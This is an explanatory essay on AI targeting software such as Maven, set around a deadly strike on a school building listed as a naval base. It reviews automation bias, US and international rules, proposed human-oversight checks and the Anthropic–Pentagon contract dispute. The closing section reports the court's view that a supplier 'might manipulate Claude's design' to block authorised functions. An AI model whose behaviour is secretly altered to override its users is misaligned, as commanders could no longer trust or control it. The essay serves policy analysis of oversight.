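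This reading needs evidence that a slower campaign would have included a check that this one left out. The clearest documented loss is the work on no-strike lists, but Bryant says the list was already out of date when he worked at the Pentagon, and that this was well known there. Nobody has published how long reviewers spent on the Minab file, or whether the pace led them to skip vetting.

On present evidence, the old error is a better explanation than anything Maven did for why the building was on the list. But the error did not make the strike inevitable, since reviewers had several chances to remove the building from the list in the days before the war. Speed or staffing may explain why nobody did, but this is unproved.

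Maven could also put a target, a weapon and a plan of attack in one program, but the analyst's note was in a tool that did not connect to the target database. An army that speeds up the path from record to strike without also speeding up corrections to the record is more likely to act on an error before anyone fixes it.

One strike doesn't show how often any of this happens. Other buildings in the database may have changed use without anyone updating their entries, and some may have been empty when missiles hit them. Minab drew scrutiny because so many children died there.

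### What Central Command changed

Central Command has responded partly by using more AI. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Bloomberg reported in September that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity near targets and must follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

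These changes address the right weakness. Public sources are especially useful because they do not depend on the Defense Intelligence Agency's label, so they can contradict it. A program can also run the same comparison on every building, including those that no reviewer finds suspicious.

A school without a website or a painted playground may trigger no alert, and officers may take the lack of an alert as proof that the building is military. Central Command could measure this risk by adding known schools and clinics to test files and counting how many the software and its users miss, but it has published no such results.

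Maven also cannot correct the official database. If Maven flags a school that the database lists as a barracks, someone at Central Command may cancel that day's strike, but the entry will stay wrong until a person changes it.

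## Rules and practices meant to keep commanders in charge

Central Command revised Maven after the Minab strike, but few of the rules governments have written for AI in war would have required it to. Most deal with weapons that choose their own targets. The rules offer much less guidance on software that recommends a target to an officer, and there is little evidence that any of them work.

### Directive 3000.09

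American policy rests on U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, which Just Security treats as roughly the same as having a human in the loop.

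American diplomats describe the directive's term "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons and situations. A warship's captain may have to exercise that judgment when approving the firing rules, since nobody can assess each incoming missile. An article in War on the Rocks defends this emphasis on judgment before a weapon is deployed, arguing that talk of a "loop" falsely implies constant oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. It also points out that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. But an officer can't tell from such flexible wording whether twenty seconds per target is enough.

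The directive mainly addresses weapons that hit something their operators did not mean to hit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version called this an "unintended engagement" and listed jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations among the causes. According to a summary from the U.S. Department of War (the Pentagon's current name), the directive requires evidence that a weapon is reliable under realistic conditions. These rules address errors like the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but they are poorly suited to errors like the one at Minab, where the missiles apparently hit the building that planners had chosen, and the planners were wrong about what it was.

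The directive also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not generally cover a program used in a headquarters to list targets. It does cover software that finds or prioritises targets as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive could therefore cover an image-recognition model on an armed drone but not the same model on an analyst's computer, although the analyst's version may influence far more strikes.

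A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would narrow that gap by extending the requirement for appropriate human judgment to military AI in general. The bill would also set a policy of using as much AI as practicable, under "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Unless Congress enacts it, alone or as part of the annual defence bill, decision support will remain largely outside the directive. If the bill passes, someone will still have to decide what counts as "appropriate" judgment for a list of 400 names.

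### Faster adoption and fewer testers

The Trump administration has concentrated on speed. In June 2026 the president directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

The Pentagon has fewer people to check what it adopts. Congress created its operational testing office in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous staff. He said the functions he was removing were redundant and the change would save more than $300 million a year.

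The army, navy and air force still test their own equipment after the cut. But the office's staff could report bad results directly to Congress, and their careers did not depend on a programme's success. This independence matters for targeting software because officers who approve strikes can rarely measure the software's error rate themselves. A system that developers update every few weeks also needs more testing than a missile that stays the same for years.

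### International commitments

Several international documents cover decision support, but none is binding. The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023 that explicitly includes decision-support systems, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states promise to train users against automation bias, define each system's uses, keep its data sources and design open to audit, and retain the ability to switch it off. These promises address real failures, but the declaration does not provide for inspections or penalties.

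The Netherlands and South Korea began the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in 2023. These too cover military AI in general. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. The UN has since added another forum on the subject, which *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes.

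The most specific proposals come from the ICRC, whose 2025 submission to the UN has an annex of 16 recommendations on decision-support systems. The ICRC recommends that armed forces first ask whether a task suits such a system, keep these systems out of nuclear command, and never let their output feed directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. It also says that legal reviewers should examine how users tend to behave as well as how the software works, and that developers should tell users about the limits of their tests, including whether they tested the system only in simulation. The ICRC bases this advice on its own research, expert discussions and long experience of war, but cites no trials of the measures.

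### What governments decided in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva under a UN weapons convention agreed to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters in The News International. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, describes how the text weakened overnight. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal force open. The consensus requirement lets any one government block the result.

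Software that only advises will probably fall outside the new instrument. In September, a UN expert group defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". An officer who approves each strike is intervening, even if he spends only a few seconds on each one. A government could therefore exempt a system from the rules by adding an approval button.

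The boundary is less clear when software supplies information to an autonomous weapon. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the September definition requires only that they operate together. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this could cover sensors and analytical tools that are merely capable of contributing to an attack. States might then have to review such tools as they review new weapons, though it is not clear that governments intended this.

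The 2025 draft proposed several measures that would also suit decision support, including limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, as well as understandable displays and steps against automation bias. But governments disagree about how much such wording adds. Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the September report's references to human judgment and control create no new legal standards.

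### What a target record should show

Headquarters can change how they work without a treaty. The Cove's article on allied standards offers five draft procedures for Australian army units because formal doctrine does not yet include any.

The easiest improvement is to give a source for every important fact in a target file, along with the date of the underlying evidence. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry, so the date of the last review would have made old information look current. If the newest image behind the label "naval base" was from 2013, showing that date would have given the approving officer a reason to ask for a newer one. Central Command now requires staff to refresh planned targets before a strike, but it has not published figures on how many errors this catches.

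Software can copy most dates automatically, so the main burden comes when a file turns out to be old and someone has to find newer evidence or drop the target.

Files should also state how uncertain their claims are, in a form that officers can use. "Confidence 83" means little to someone who does not know how the model produced it. "Of the last 100 buildings with this score, 12 were civilian" is much clearer, but someone has to find out what those buildings were. The file could also list what nobody has checked, such as whether people have moved into the basement. More detail does not guarantee better decisions, though, because it may only make officers more willing to strike.

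### A first opinion and a second one

A headquarters can hide the software's recommendation until the analyst has recorded her own view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with people using a simulated AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that made people think before accepting the advice reduced over-reliance, compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, which suggests that busy staff may look for ways around them.

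Choosing ingredients is very different from choosing targets. Another difficulty is that when software has found a building, the analyst already knows it was flagged as a target. The headquarters could give her unlabeled images and mix in some ordinary buildings, so that she has to work out which ones look military. This takes extra time and makes most sense when she can judge from the evidence in front of her. It would help little with a list of names based on phone records she cannot interpret.

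Adding a second reviewer, the more familiar remedy, may not reduce errors. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated directions and to miss events that the automation had not flagged. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second.

Suppose 20 of 100 proposed targets are wrong and the first reviewer catches 15, leaving five. A second reviewer who works separately and is just as good would leave only one or two. But if he sees the first reviewer's signature, assumes the work is sound and catches only one error in ten, four or five will remain, and the second review will have added little.

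Even independent reviewers can miss the same error if they use the same evidence, as reviewers of the Minab file would have. The second reviewer needs a different source, such as a recent photograph or a business directory, and permission to send the file back.

Any extra approval can become routine, particularly when reviewers almost never find a mistake. A targeting headquarters can check for this by planting errors in test files, such as known schools listed as targets. Airports do something similar when they show luggage screeners images of fake weapons. The headquarters would have to keep test files strictly apart from live ones, because a planted error that reached an aircrew could lead to a strike on civilians.

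### Stopping, logging and auditing

Someone must be able to halt the software, because reviewing targets one at a time does not stop a fault that affects hundreds of them. The ICRC wants forces to suspend a system when they find a serious problem, and to modify, test and review it again before they resume using it. Whoever has the power to stop the system should be close enough to notice the fault, as the data owner was in the warehouse example, and should not need permission from an officer who has a quota to meet.

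Pausing a system helps only if someone uses the pause to fix the problem. The Army put its Patriot batteries on standby after the first shootdown in 2003, yet another battery soon killed an American pilot. A headquarters must also be able to work while the software is off. If it has replaced hundreds of analysts with 20 people using Maven, its commander will be very reluctant to halt Maven in the middle of a campaign. Keeping extra analysts trained is expensive, but without them the commander has little practical ability to halt the software.

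Logs can show which faults justify halting the system. They should record what the software recommended, what the officer decided and why. Officers should have to give a reason for approving a target as well as for refusing one. Short reasons can turn into stock phrases, and officers will soon refuse fewer targets if their commander punishes frequent refusals.

Auditors need to examine a random sample of both approved and refused targets. If they examined only approvals, a headquarters that rejected every difficult case would look excellent. The auditors should not work for the officer who set the pace of targeting, and they need fresh evidence, because if they only reread the original file, they may repeat its mistake.

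### Limits by place and type of target

A commander can also decide beforehand where software may nominate targets and of what kind. For example, he might allow it to propose radars and missile launchers in open country but not individuals or buildings in a town. Such limits help prevent the use of a system in conditions where it works poorly, such as the snow that reportedly reduced Maven's performance in Ukraine. They also ease the burden on tired reviewers.

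Such limits take little staff time once written, but an enemy who learns that the software does not search towns may move launchers into those towns. Human analysts could still search there, but more slowly. Each limit also needs an expiry date and a person responsible for it, because a commander under pressure can loosen it as easily as Israeli officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold.

No experiment has shown how much these limits reduce civilian harm. The Navy's record with Aegis is encouraging, but it comes mostly from peacetime and from a system that tracks aircraft and missiles.

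### What the checks would cost

The times below are invented, for a headquarters that considers 100 targets a day.

| Practice | Time assumed | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Check dates, sources and stated uncertainty | 5 minutes per target | 8.3 |
| Record a judgment before seeing the advice | 10 minutes per target | 16.7 |
| Second independent review | 30 minutes per target | 50 |
| Log a reason for each approval or refusal | 2 minutes per target | 3.3 |
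| Audit five approved and five refused targets | 2 hours per audited target | 20 |
| Total | | 98.3 |

This comes to about 12 people working eight-hour shifts. At 1,000 targets a day, with the same number of audits, the work would take about 100 people. Training 200 users for three days a year would add 600 working days.

A hundred extra people would be five times the 20 who ran the Maven exercise, but only 5% of the 2,000 in the Iraq war cell that served as its benchmark. If the assumptions are roughly right, an army could staff all these checks and still keep most of the labour that software saves. Finding people with the right skills may be harder. Jack Shanahan could barely recruit targeting specialists in 2017, and the military has since lost many of its experts on civilian harm.

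Checks also take time, which matters most when a target may soon move. The ICRC suggests slowing down at certain points, and an army could reserve the full set of checks for fixed targets near civilians. Urgent targets would then get fewer checks beforehand, which is a good reason to audit more of them afterwards.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits, and one attempt to do so ended in court in 2026. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

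According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth ordered officials in January to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In early March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

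Anthropic's Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but argued that the best current models were not reliable enough to run them and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, because the government may lawfully buy scattered data that AI can combine into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He agreed that military decisions belonged to the department, and presented the two limits as conditions on a product, which a supplier may lawfully set.

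The government replied that the law, elected leaders and the military chain of command should decide how the armed forces use their tools. Officials said they did not want to conduct illegal surveillance or use weapons without human involvement. They objected to giving a private company a say in operations because voters cannot remove its executives and commanders cannot give them orders.

Courts have ruled differently on two separate legal designations of Anthropic. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block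 authorised functions. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review.

The fear of manipulation raises a real question of command authority, because an officer cannot judge how far to trust software if its maker might secretly change its behaviour during a war. But this is a much stronger argument against secret changes than against limits that both sides can read in a contract before signing. The government's reply also doesn't refute Anthropic's point about reliability, because a use can be lawful in principle and still be beyond what a model does well. If the two sides cannot agree, the government can buy from someone else, but the disagreement alone does not justify punishing the company, as the California judge found the Pentagon had done.

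Neither of Anthropic's two limits covered decision support. Claude was already part of Maven, and the company's terms allowed that use as long as people decided on the attacks. If the Pentagon had accepted both limits, an officer could still have approved a target within seconds.

Other contract terms would probably help commanders more when software gives advice. Contracts could require suppliers to disclose known weaknesses, give notice before they change a model, and keep each version available long enough for the army to test its replacement. The government should take the same care when it changes supplier, because a new model given the same files may rank targets differently. The order to remove Claude came a week into the Iran campaign.
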